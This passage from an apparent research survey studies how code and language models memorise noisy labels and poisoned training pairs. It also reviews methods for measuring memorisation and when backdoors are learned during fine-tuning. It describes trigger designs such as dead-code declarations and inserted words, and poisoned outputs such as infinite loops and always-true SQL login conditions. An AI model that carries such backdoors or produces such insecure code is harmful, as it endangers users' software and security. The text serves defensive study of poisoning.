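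### Bigger models, and answers hidden in the input

The extended version adds a Java dataset of about 4 million methods, along with four more models and tasks in Python and Ruby. It also offers a reason for the difference between the first two models: code2vec has 63 to 368 million parameters, depending on the dataset, roughly 10 to 16 times as many as code2seq. Capacity could explain the difference, but the models also differ in design, and Rabin and colleagues did not vary the size of either while keeping the rest fixed.

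Three of the new models looked for misused variables in Python functions. For each function, the model had to identify the misused variable or report that there was no bug. When 75% or more of the labels were wrong, the models marked almost every function as correct.

The way the noise was constructed may explain this. At 75% noise, three-quarters of the buggy functions are labelled "no bug", so "no bug" is the best answer for them. Three-quarters of the correct functions have a false bug at a random position, but because those positions are scattered, "no bug" is usually still the most common single answer. A model that stores no individual pairs can therefore do no better than to answer "no bug" every time.

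Rabin and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeBERT on Ruby for up to 50 epochs. When the model learned to write comments, its training score stayed close to the one it reached with clean data at most noise levels, but its validation score got worse. It had trouble fitting the training set only when every comment was wrong. In code search, the model had to say whether a description matched a piece of code. With only two labels, 100% noise swaps them, and the model can learn the swapped task as easily as the original. Random-label tests are therefore misleading for yes-or-no tasks at high noise levels.

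Rabin and colleagues also ran experiments that altered the inputs and kept the original labels. In the variable-misuse data, they replaced the faulty variable with the word `BUGGY` and the correct one with `TARGET`, and marked bug-free functions with `NONBUGGY`. When every training function contained these words, two of the models reached perfect training scores almost immediately, but they performed near chance on test functions without the words. Deleting a random statement from each method hardly affected method-name prediction.

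The same kinds of model that struggled with scattered wrong labels learned a consistent cue immediately, which suggests that a shared rule is easier to learn than many separate exceptions. But the cue always led to the correct answer and appeared in at least a quarter of the pairs in the noisy sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn a cue that appeared in only 1% of its data.

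### Scattered errors and errors that agree

If scattered errors do little harm because no single wrong answer is common enough to outweigh the right one, errors that agree with each other should do more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*. Their main dataset, Java250, has 75,000 Java programs, of which 45,000 are for training. Each program is labelled with the programming problem it solves, out of 250, and the dataset's creators had already checked the labels.

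For random noise, Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed labels to any other class. For flip noise, they always changed class y to class y + 1, so all the wrong labels for a class were the same. They compared two 7-million-parameter networks trained from scratch, LSTM and GIN, with three pre-trained models of 125 million parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test programs.

| Model | No noise | 10% random | 50% random | 10% flip | 40% flip |
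|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.04 | 86.68 | 56.57 | 83.64 | 56.32 |
| GIN | 93.23 | 89.16 | 78.73 | 85.17 | 61.42 |
| CodeBERT | 98.05 | 97.57 | 96.05 | 97.43 | 85.58 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.26 | 97.62 | 96.48 | 97.77 | 87.85 |
| UnixCoder | 98.39 | 97.86 | 96.67 | 97.75 | 90.21 |

CodeBERT lost 2 points when half its labels were random, but more than 12 when 40% were flipped. Random noise gives each wrong class about 0.2% of the labels for a given problem, while flip noise gives a single wrong class 40%, close to the 60% that are right. Like flipped labels, poisoned pairs have targets that agree with each other, so random-label tests probably understate the harm poisoning can do. However, flip noise has no trigger, so it lowers the score on clean test data, which a good backdoor does not.

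The pre-trained models were much more robust than the small ones, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training. They did not train a 125-million-parameter model from scratch, so size could also have contributed. However, in experiments by Rabin and colleagues, extra parameters seemed to make memorisation easier, which suggests that size alone did not protect the pre-trained models.

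CodeBERT resisted random labels in this experiment but fitted random comments in the other study, perhaps because the tasks and stopping rules differed. Rabin and colleagues followed training for up to 50 epochs, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training according to the score on a validation set. The validation labels in this experiment were clean. CodeBERT's validation accuracy stayed high for many epochs, and models tend to learn regular pairs before noisy ones, so early stopping may have ended training before CodeBERT memorised the wrong labels.

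A low test score after training on noisy labels is not, by itself, evidence of memorisation. As a simple way of finding wrong labels, Wang, Zhang and colleagues flagged every training program for which the model's prediction differed from the label. With 50% random noise, CodeBERT's predictions differed from 99.99% of the wrong labels, so it had memorised practically none of them. The LSTM's predictions differed from 99.83%, yet it was right on only 56.57% of test programs. Its precision implies that its predictions also differed from about 35% of the correct labels. If these predictions come from the early-stopped models, as the procedure implies, the LSTM's problem was mostly a failure to learn the task.

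### Whether noise-handling methods helped

Methods for handling wrong labels generally try to identify suspicious pairs and leave them out of training. In classification, how much they helped depended on the model and the type of noise. With half the labels random, they raised the LSTM's accuracy by 9 to 21 points, but CodeBERT's by no more than about 1 point, because it had lost little accuracy to the noise. On random noise, the simple check for disagreement did as well as most of the specialised methods, and it did best of all for CodeBERT at 50% noise.

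With 40% flip noise, the pre-trained models had more room to improve. TracIn, which estimates how strongly each training pair affects the model's loss on that same pair, raised CodeBERT's score from 85.58% to 97.06%. Confident Learning, which uses the model's class probabilities to find doubtful labels, raised it to 94.27%, and simple disagreement raised it to 91.79%. RobustTrainer, which compares a program's internal features with those typical of its class, made CodeBERT slightly worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave TracIn the true share of wrong labels, an advantage that developers would not have.

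Real errors were harder to find than artificial ones. Devign is a dataset of C code labelled for security vulnerabilities. Human reviewers had checked 60 of the "vulnerable" examples in its training set. With CodeBERT, Confident Learning identified the mislabelled ones with an F1 of 80%, compared with about 97% for artificial noise at a rate of 10%. TracIn scored 52%, well below the simple disagreement check at 75%. This ranking is uncertain because the recall figures imply that only 11 of the 60 examples were mislabelled, so a single example changes recall by nine points.

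For generation tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested only TracIn and the plain loss, because most noise-handling methods need a fixed set of classes. They asked six researchers to rate 100 Java code-comment pairs from 0 to 2. More than 80% of the pairs averaged above 1, which suggests less noise than the 41% that Shi and colleagues had found in the same dataset with a rule-based tool. Pairs with better ratings tended to have lower loss, but TracIn's scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the summarisation models without the suspicious pairs, so their experiment does not show whether filtering improves generated comments.

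In one of their examples, a method called `or` had a comment about a database table that did not describe the code at all. The raters gave the comment 0, but its loss was the 13th lowest of the 100. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think comments of this form were so common in the training set that the model had learned to produce them. This matters for poisoning because a high loss can point to an isolated mistake, but a wrong target that appears often enough becomes easy to predict.

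### Newer models

Researchers have done little of this testing on current code models. The closest recent repeat, *MANTRA* (2025), tested five models, including CodeLlama, StarCoder, CodeT5+ and Qwen, on summarising code and classifying commits by purpose, with 0, 5, 10 and 15% label noise. Noise lowered accuracy, and the models took longer to fit the corrupted pairs. *MANTRA* also tested a filter that separates probably clean pairs from probably noisy ones during fine-tuning. With the filter, CodeLlama and CodeT5+ lost less than 3% of their BLEU or F1 at the highest noise level, and Qwen, the model most sensitive to noise, recovered more than half of its lost accuracy. Because the tests stopped at 15% noise, they cannot show whether these models would fit mostly random targets, as code2vec did.

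Outside code, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong labels with typing and grammatical errors across several language tasks and model families. Wrong labels did the most damage in every case, while the other errors occasionally brought small improvements.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic with some false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By the end of training, the models reproduced the false answers almost perfectly and still solved nearly all the new sums in the validation set. This shows that a model can memorise wrong pairs with almost no loss of accuracy on clean examples, though code models may not do this as well because code summarisation lacks the exact rule that arithmetic has.

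## Measuring what a model has stored from particular training examples

Random-label tests can show that a model has memorised many wrong targets, but they are not designed to show whether it has stored a particular pair. To test that, researchers either compare models trained with and without the pair, or prompt a single trained model and check how much of the pair it reproduces. Most of these measures come from privacy research, where researchers worry that a model might reveal a password or proprietary code. They need some adjustment for poisoned pairs.

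### Training with and without the example

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on an example makes to a model's predictions about that same example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

where S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. The formula subtracts the average score of models that never saw x from the average score of models that did. Zhang and colleagues use per-token accuracy for M, which is the share of tokens in x that the model ranks first, given the tokens before them. With loss instead of accuracy, the subtraction runs the other way, because a lower loss is better.

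Consider the noisy repair pair whose target changes a timeout to `60` for no visible reason. Suppose models trained on the pair give `60` a probability of 0.9 (a loss of 0.105), and models trained without it give 0.001 (a loss of 6.91). Leaving the pair out raises the loss on that token by 6.8. But if the target has 152 tokens, the average length in Bugs2Fix, and the other 151 are unaffected, the mean loss rises by only 0.045, and accuracy changes by one token in 152, or 0.007. A model could memorise the wrong part of a pair completely and still get a score close to zero over the whole target, so for noisy and poisoned pairs it makes more sense to score only the wrong tokens.

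Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, because retraining a model for every example would take far too much compute. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. They scored a document by how much more accurate the models trained on it were than the others. A news item written in capital letters scored 0.65, a difference of 65 percentage points. A templated article about stock options scored only 0.036, because the other models had seen many almost identical articles. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models trained on them could not learn them.

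Poisoned pairs may score low for the same reason as templated articles. If 1% of Bugs2Fix is poisoned, a random quarter of the data still contains about 117 of the 467 poisoned pairs. A model trained without one particular poisoned pair could learn the backdoor from the others and would then predict the infinite loop for the missing pair too, so that pair's counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero even though the backdoor worked. Leaving out all the poisoned pairs together would reveal their effect. By this reasoning, a memorised noisy pair should score high on its own, while pairs that teach a shared rule should score high only when left out as a group. Zhang and colleagues did not test this on poisoned data.

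*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the same definition, so the definition is still current. The other measures need less computation because they can start from a single trained model.

### Planting a secret and ranking it

A canary is a made-up secret that researchers add to the training data so that they can look for it afterwards. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure called exposure, which ranks the canary against every other value that could have been planted in its place, according to the probability the model gives each one:

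$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here |R| is the number of possible values, which is 10,000 for a four-digit code. If the model ranks the planted code first, its exposure is 13.29, the maximum. At rank 100 it is 6.64, and at rank 5,000 it is 1. Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that the expected exposure is about 1 if the model has memorised nothing. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so exposures from different sets of candidates are not directly comparable. Even if the model ranks the code first, it may not write the code when prompted.

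Researchers have recently used exposure to help distinguish storage from a learned rule. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on input-target pairs, computing the loss only on the target. In one experiment, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify messages from bank customers. Each canary's target also contained a customer's name and a four-digit reference code. The input either showed the code or had "[redacted]" in its place.

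Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the training inputs hid the code. When the inputs showed the code, median exposure, measured with the code hidden, was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. For these pairs, the model reproduced every code as long as the input contained it, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it always copied that one instead. It had learned to copy whatever code was in the input and had stored almost nothing about the individual codes.

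The rest of the dataset also affects a canary's exposure. In the same task, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries appearing four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared equally often. The median rose to the maximum of 13.29 when some other canaries were repeated more often. A result for one planted example may therefore not hold for the same example in another training set.

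Exposure can't be used unchanged to measure memorisation of an unwanted output like `while(true)`. The baseline of 1 applies only if every candidate was equally likely to be the secret. `while(true)` is common in Java, so a clean model would already rank it above most other four-token strings. An experimenter could draw the unwanted output at random from a set of similar statements, or subtract the exposure of the same output in a model trained on clean data.

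### Prompting with the start of a file

Extraction is a more direct test. The researcher takes a sequence from the training data, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the rest (the suffix). The usual version uses greedy decoding, where the software picks the most probable token at every step. For N sequences with prefixes p_i and suffixes s_i, the extraction rate is

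$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(f(p_i)=s_i\big)$$

where f(p_i) is the model's greedy output. If 549 suffixes out of 1,000 match exactly, the rate is 54.9%.

*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) reports the share of "extractable pre-training data" that could be retrieved from StarCoder2-15B, an open code model with 15 billion parameters. This is a share of 1,000 samples of Java code from The Stack v2, not of everything the model trained on or everything it can reproduce. Each sample was 300 tokens long and had more than three duplicates in the training corpus. The model received 250 tokens and had to produce the other 50. Duplicated code is easier to extract, so the rate for the whole corpus is presumably much lower.

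After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 20,000 other Java files, it completed only 23.5% of the same samples. With a prefix of 100 tokens, the rate fell from 45.5% to 15.5%. The old prompts no longer produced many of the samples, but that does not prove that the model had lost the information, since a different prompt might still retrieve it.

In contrast, the models became better at reproducing the fine-tuning files, which came from projects whose licences had kept them out of StarCoder2's training data. Salerno and colleagues grouped the samples by how many copies the fine-tuning set contained, and tested 1,000 from each group with a 100-token prefix. The table gives the extraction rate after three epochs and the gain over the same model before fine-tuning.

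| Copies in the fine-tuning set | 3B model, rate | 3B model, gain (points) | 15B model, rate | 15B model, gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 2.5 | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 17.2 | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 45.1% | 32.9 | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 63.1% | 36.8 | 60.9% | 30.9 |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that small models are more prone to leaking their fine-tuning data. The bottom row supports this, especially the gain, but the other rows do not. For code with one, two or three copies, the larger model both reproduced more and gained more. Even in the bottom group, the larger model had the higher rate when the prefix was 250 tokens long, at 88.8% against 81.5%. Their conclusion seems to apply to heavily repeated code under short prompts, rather than to fine-tuning data in general.

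An exact match is also weaker evidence of memorisation for a repair pair than for an ordinary file, because the model can copy most of the target from the buggy method in the input. In a 150-token target, perhaps 145 tokens could be copied this way. The remaining few are the useful evidence, and in a poisoned pair they include the attacker's tokens.

### Random sampling and near matches

Greedy decoding can miss a suffix that the model would often produce in normal use, because most software picks tokens with some randomness. Probabilistic extraction multiplies the probabilities of the suffix's tokens to get the chance that the model writes the whole suffix in one attempt:

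$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(s_t)$$

If a model generates a training example with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that the example appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) counts an example as extractable if this chance reaches a chosen level.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. LLaMA 1 13B, an older language model from Meta, generates the exact suffix with a probability of 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts. Ten attempts would produce the exact text at least once with a probability of about 79%. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation, so a greedy test records a failure.

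The same calculation applies to unwanted code. If a poisoned model gives `while` a probability of 0.01 at some position, a user who draws 100 samples has a 63% chance of seeing it there at least once.

Exact matching also misses copies with trivial changes. In the Gatsby example, the greedy continuation differs only slightly from the book and has a probability of 0.1477, and another near match has a probability of 0.0671. Together with the exact text, they bring the probability of a close copy to at least 0.36. There are too many near matches to check them all, so Cooper and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends those. They then add up the probabilities of the final continuations that are within five token edits of the original. This raises the lower bound for the Gatsby sequence to 0.716.

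They also tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test found about four times as many sequences as the usual one. On 5,000 Wikipedia sequences written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed near zero. None of the tested text was code, where a few edits can matter a great deal. `while(true)` is four tokens long, so a correct repair that leaves it out would be within five edits of the poisoned target. A near-match test would count that repair as a copy of the poison unless the researcher also checked for the loop.

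### Code that is reworded but does the same thing

A model can also reproduce the logic of a training function with different names and a different structure, and text matching will usually miss it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, look for such cases by running the code. They prompt the model with a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the preceding context, and compare the function it writes with the original. Both functions run on the same N inputs, and their functional similarity is

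$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(\text{Exec}(x,I_k)=\text{Exec}(x^{*},I_k)\big)$$

where x is the original, x* is the model's version and Exec is everything observable about a run on input I_k, including return values, errors and changes to files. If the two functions agree on eight inputs out of ten, the similarity is 0.8.

A function counts as functionally memorised if it meets three conditions. The similarity must be at least 0.8. The BLEU score must be below 0.75, which excludes close copies. A reference model that was not trained on the target data must also fail to write an equivalent function from the same prompt.

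Real functions rarely run on their own, because they depend on other packages and on files or services that the test machine doesn't have. Meeus and colleagues used a coding agent, Claude Code, to build a working environment for each function and write ten test inputs. They accepted a result only if the original function ran on at least eight of the inputs and gave at least two different outputs, and the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines. About 90% of the functions passed these checks.

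The study covers four open models: OLMo-3 7B, OLMo-3 32B, StarCoder (15B) and CrystalCoder (7B). For OLMo-3 and CrystalCoder, the reference was a checkpoint saved before the training stage that contained the target code. For StarCoder, it was the base version, before further training on Python. Another language model selected functions with non-trivial logic, such as hard-coded business rules, and the researchers sampled up to 5,000 of these per dataset.

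| Model | Functionally memorised, share of the selected functions |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B | 0.3–0.5% |

In one example, OLMo-3 32B reproduced the values that a function had hard-coded for specific cities, but in a completely different layout. The BLEU score was only 0.26, but the function's outputs matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, compared with none for the reference model's version. Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged for OLMo-3 32B. Of the functions that text matching did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the originals.

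Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the later training stage contained much more than the sampled functions, so some of these cases may arise because the target model is better at coding than its reference, rather than because it memorised the functions. They also found that the Python functions OLMo-3 32B reproduced in reworded form had an average of 83 variants in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with about 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Learning logic from dozens of variants is closer to learning a rule than to storing one example.

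Running the code would catch some poison that text matching misses. If a model wrote `for(;;)` instead of `while(true)`, a search for the original loop would find nothing, but the program would still hang. The triggerless attack that Improta examined is harder to catch this way. Its insecure code does the same job as the secure version, so the two would probably behave alike except on inputs that exploit the security hole.

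### Why code needs a control

A competent model can complete many passages of code without having seen the file they come from. After `public String getName() {`, almost any Java model will write `return name;`. Licence headers are an extreme case, because thousands of files contain the same text. Before any fine-tuning, the StarCoder2 models that Salerno and colleagues tested could already complete 25 to 30% of the fine-tuning samples with the most copies. In a hand-sorted set of 917 fine-tuning samples, the 3B model could complete 120 before fine-tuning, and 107 of those were licences. A model that can recite a licence has certainly memorised it, but not necessarily from the dataset under test.

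*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorise documentation, data structures and some unique snippets as well as boilerplate. To distinguish memorised code from chance matches, a researcher needs either a control model that has not trained on the code or comparable code that the model has never seen. In the functional memorisation study, OLMo-3 32B completed 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but its reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that the trained model reproduced and the reference model did not.

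*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured extraction depends on the length of the suffix the model must reproduce. The paper tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% estimated from the later ones. It could therefore have achieved about a quarter of the apparent extraction without having seen the passages. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Unwanted code in a poisoned pair can be four tokens long or less, and code is probably more predictable than an encyclopedia, so a short match without a control is very weak evidence of memorisation.

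Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. Each sequence gets a score, such as its extraction probability, and the p-value for a training sequence is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of unseen sequences scoring at least as high}}{N+1}$$

where N is the number of unseen sequences. If 2 out of 99 score at least as high as the training sequence, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. The test assumes that the unseen sequences are otherwise like the training ones, and that they really are unseen. The second condition is awkward for code, because programmers copy old functions into new projects. Such copies make the test too cautious, since the model will score well on supposedly unseen code that it has in fact memorised.

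A poisoning experiment makes it easier to tell whether an output came from particular training examples. The experimenter has the dataset both with and without the poison and can fine-tune the same starting model on each. If both models produce an unwanted output equally often, it didn't come from the poison.

### Three sets of inputs for a poisoned pair

The attack success rate measures how often the trigger works on unseen inputs. It is not enough to determine whether the model has also stored the individual poisoned pairs. A low rate could mean either that the model learned nothing or that it stored the pairs without learning the general rule. Testing the model on three sets of inputs would help to separate these possibilities. The following comparison is analysis rather than a published result. It adapts the approach of Schwarzschild and colleagues, who did not study poisoning, by changing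 what the model can see at test time.

The experimenter tests the model on three sets of inputs: the poisoned inputs from the training data, unseen inputs with the trigger added, and the same unseen inputs without it. For each set, the experimenter counts how often the model produces the unwanted output and compares this with the count for a model trained on clean data.

| Poisoned training inputs | Unseen inputs with the trigger | Unseen inputs without the trigger | Likely explanation |
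|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The model stored individual pairs |
| High | High | Low | The model learned the trigger rule |
| High | High | High | The model produces the output whether or not the trigger is there |
| Low | Low | Low | This test finds neither storage nor a rule |

Real results will often fall between these rows, and two differences help interpret them. The effect of the trigger is the rate on triggered unseen inputs minus the rate on untriggered unseen inputs. The extra success on pairs the model has trained on is the rate on poisoned training inputs minus the rate on triggered unseen inputs. Suppose a model writes the infinite loop for 98% of its poisoned training inputs, 91% of unseen methods with `int VAR = 0;` and 0.1% of unseen methods without it. The trigger accounts for about 91 points and storage for perhaps 7. If the rate on unseen methods with the trigger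 were 3% instead, the trigger would account for only about 3 points, and most of the behaviour would depend on the model having trained on those particular methods.

The extra success on training inputs can understate how much the model has stored. When the trigger works almost every time, the rule alone can produce the loop on the training inputs, so any stored copies of the pairs make no visible difference. Deleting the trigger from the poisoned training inputs would reveal stored copies. A model that relies on the rule should then write an ordinary repair, while one that has stored the pair may still write the loop in response to the rest of the method. This test works only if the training set excludes the clean original of each pair, because a model trained on the original would have learned the correct repair for exactly that input.

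The difference can also overstate how much the model has stored if the unseen methods are unlike the training ones, for example because they are longer or come from other projects. A fair comparison would draw all the methods from one pool, poison some for training and keep the rest for testing.

Counting how many poisoned inputs produce the unwanted output is too crude when there are very few poisoned pairs. With five, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each pair changes the measured rate by 20 percentage points. The probability the model assigns to the unwanted output would be more informative than a yes or no for each input.

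Pairs without a trigger can't be tested in the same way. A noisy pair has no feature that can be added to unseen inputs, so only extraction and counterfactual memorisation apply. For triggerless poison, the test can compare requests that resemble the attacker's chosen descriptions with unrelated requests, instead of comparing triggered with untriggered inputs. The rates are again hard to interpret without the clean-trained control.

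## When in training poisoned pairs are learned

Researchers usually measure attack success rate only after training. Measuring it after each epoch shows when the model learned the backdoor, and whether it had learned its ordinary task by then. Yang and colleagues found that code models learn the backdoor late in training, while most studies of image classifiers find that the model learns the backdoor before its ordinary task. Several defences work only if the model learns the two in a particular order.

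### Five code models and six kinds of trigger

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets, using batches of 12 pairs. The network changes once per batch, so the number of updates in the table is calculated from that batch size.

| Dataset | Task | Training pairs | Epochs | Updates per epoch | Poisoning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra | Write Python with embedded database queries from a description | 1,600 | 20 | about 133 | 1%, 2%, 5% |
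| Pisces | The same in Java | 1,600 | 20 | about 133 | 1%, 2%, 5% |
| Bugs2Fix | Repair a buggy Java method | 46,680 | 2 | 3,890 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% |

The five pre-trained models were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT (125 million parameters each), CodeT5 and CodeT5+ (220 million each) and CodeGen (350 million). Yang and colleagues later repeated part of the Lyra experiment on three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They list a single random seed, so the variation in timing between runs is unknown.

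Three of the six triggers alter written descriptions. RIPPLe inserts the meaningless word `bb` at one random place, BadPre inserts it at three, and Grammar rewords the description to fit a fixed sentence template. The other three alter code. FuncName gives the method a fixed name such as `foo`, DeadCode inserts the declaration from the running example, and AFRAIDOOR renames variables differently in each input. The unwanted output for bug repair is again the infinite loop. For Lyra and Pisces, it is a database query with a condition that is always true, which could let someone log in without a valid password.

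### A flat score and a sudden jump

Yang and colleagues followed two of these set-ups through training, Lyra with BadPre and Bugs2Fix with DeadCode. The BLEU score on clean validation data stayed flat. Attack success started low, then rose sharply after what they call a critical point. In a later comparison of loss functions on Lyra, attack success under cross-entropy jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch.

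The paper does not specify which model the 90% refers to, but it is presumably not CodeBERT, which finished at 57% with this trigger. The comparison used a poisoning rate of 5%, or 80 pairs, so the model had seen poisoned pairs at most 240 times by the end of the third epoch.

They explain the delay by early learning, an idea from research on random label noise. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. *Early-Learning Regularization* describes a first phase in which a network fits the correctly labelled examples and a second in which it memorises the mislabelled ones. These results don't directly apply to backdoors, because poisoned pairs share a rule that randomly mislabelled examples lack.

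The flat BLEU score also means that the curves show only half of the early-learning pattern. If the model learned the main patterns of the data first, its clean score should rise before attack success does. The curves show attack success rising late, but BLEU was already near its final level at the first measurement, so they don't show the model learning the ordinary task first. BLEU may also be insensitive on Bugs2Fix, because copying the buggy method already reproduces most of the reference answer.

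The plot of CodeT5's hidden states gives some evidence of what the model learned, but not of when it learned it. The plot shows the two directions in which the last layer's states varied most. Before fine-tuning, the points were spread fairly evenly. Fine-tuning on clean data drew them closer together, while fine-tuning on poisoned data spread them out. Only poisoned fine-tuning separated triggered inputs from untriggered ones.

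The three trigger words must change the clean model's hidden states somehow, but a two-dimensional plot leaves out smaller differences, so the points can still appear mixed. Poisoning made the difference large enough to show in the plot. Plotting the hidden states after each epoch would show whether the groups separate gradually or only when attack success jumps.

### Image classifiers usually learn the backdoor first

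*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite order. The study poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time, and tracked the average training loss separately for poisoned and clean images. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones over the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal features.

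They attribute this to the backdoor being the easier task. A clean dataset contains difficult images that take many epochs to learn, whereas a trigger gives the network an explicit shortcut to one class. Li and colleagues go further and argue that any successful backdoor must be easy to learn, because otherwise the attacker would need far more poisoned examples.

In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) mostly confirmed the finding with a different network. They also counted how often the network got a training image right in one epoch and wrong in the next, and found that it rarely forgot a poisoned image once it had learned it. For a long period, the gradients from poisoned images also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than those from clean images, meaning that they agreed with each other more, as would be expected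 if the poisoned images all train the same rule.

BadNets, an attack that puts a small patch on the image, was an exception. The loss on poisoned training images did not fall below the loss on clean ones, yet the attack success rate on test images was much higher than the accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random transformations applied to training images sometimes cut off the patch.

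A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the transformation removes the patch from one poisoned image in five, and the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.01 on those images, so each has a loss of 4.6. Even if the loss on the other four is zero, the average for poisoned images is 0.92, which could easily exceed the average for clean images. The backdoor still works at test time because the patch is intact.

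Li and colleagues saw the loss fall quickly for BadNets too, but they had switched off such transformations because these weaken backdoors. This supports the suspicion, although the two studies also used different networks. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work, in which networks were more accurate on clean images early in training, covered only simple BadNets attacks.

### Late by which clock

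Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these experiments because an epoch can contain five poisoned examples or 5,000. The next table instead shows the number of presentations of poisoned examples. It includes Wang and colleagues' CodeT5+ run.

| Study | Poisoned examples | Point reached | Poisoned presentations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code summaries | 5 | Over 90% success after 4 epochs | 20 |
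| Yang and colleagues, Lyra with BadPre | 80 | Nearly 90% success by the third epoch | At most 240 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | Loss almost zero after 2 epochs, for six attacks | 10,000 |

By this count the code models learned much faster. The comparison is loose, because a loss near zero is a stricter standard than a working attack. The image models may have reached high success rates much sooner. But the Lyra backdoor was learned late only relative to the clean task, and it didn't need an unusual amount of poison.

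Language-model training curves also suggest that the number of poisoned examples seen is a better guide to when the poison is learned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered a fixed number of poisoned documents, each linking a trigger to gibberish, through the training data, and gave the larger models correspondingly more clean text.

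With 500 poisoned documents, every model learned the backdoor at about the same fraction of training. By then the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, but the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples seen.

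The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

If that is right, delays should look very different on Yang and colleagues' datasets. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 46% of Lyra's batches contain at least one poisoned pair, which makes roughly 185 such updates in three epochs. On Bugs2Fix at 1%, only 11% of batches do, but there are so many batches that the model would reach 185 before the middle of the first epoch. A delay of that length would be invisible to anyone who measured only at the end of each epoch. (The triggers and tasks differ, so the true number may not be the same.)

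### Why the backdoor might come first or last

Pre-training is the most obvious difference between the image classifiers and the code models. A ten-class classifier trained from scratch initially gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so clean and poisoned images both have a loss of about 2.3. A pre-trained code model may already give an ordinary token a probability of 0.9 and the first token of the infinite loop 0.001, so their losses before fine-tuning are about 0.1 and 6.9. The model has little left to learn about the clean token, so it can hardly learn the backdoor first.

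The poison in the CIFAR-10 experiment was also a dominant pattern. It made up ten per cent of the 50,000 images, or 5,000, as many as each of the ten real classes contains. If networks learn dominant patterns first, a group of that size with a common mark should be among the first things they learn, which would make the image results compatible with early learning.

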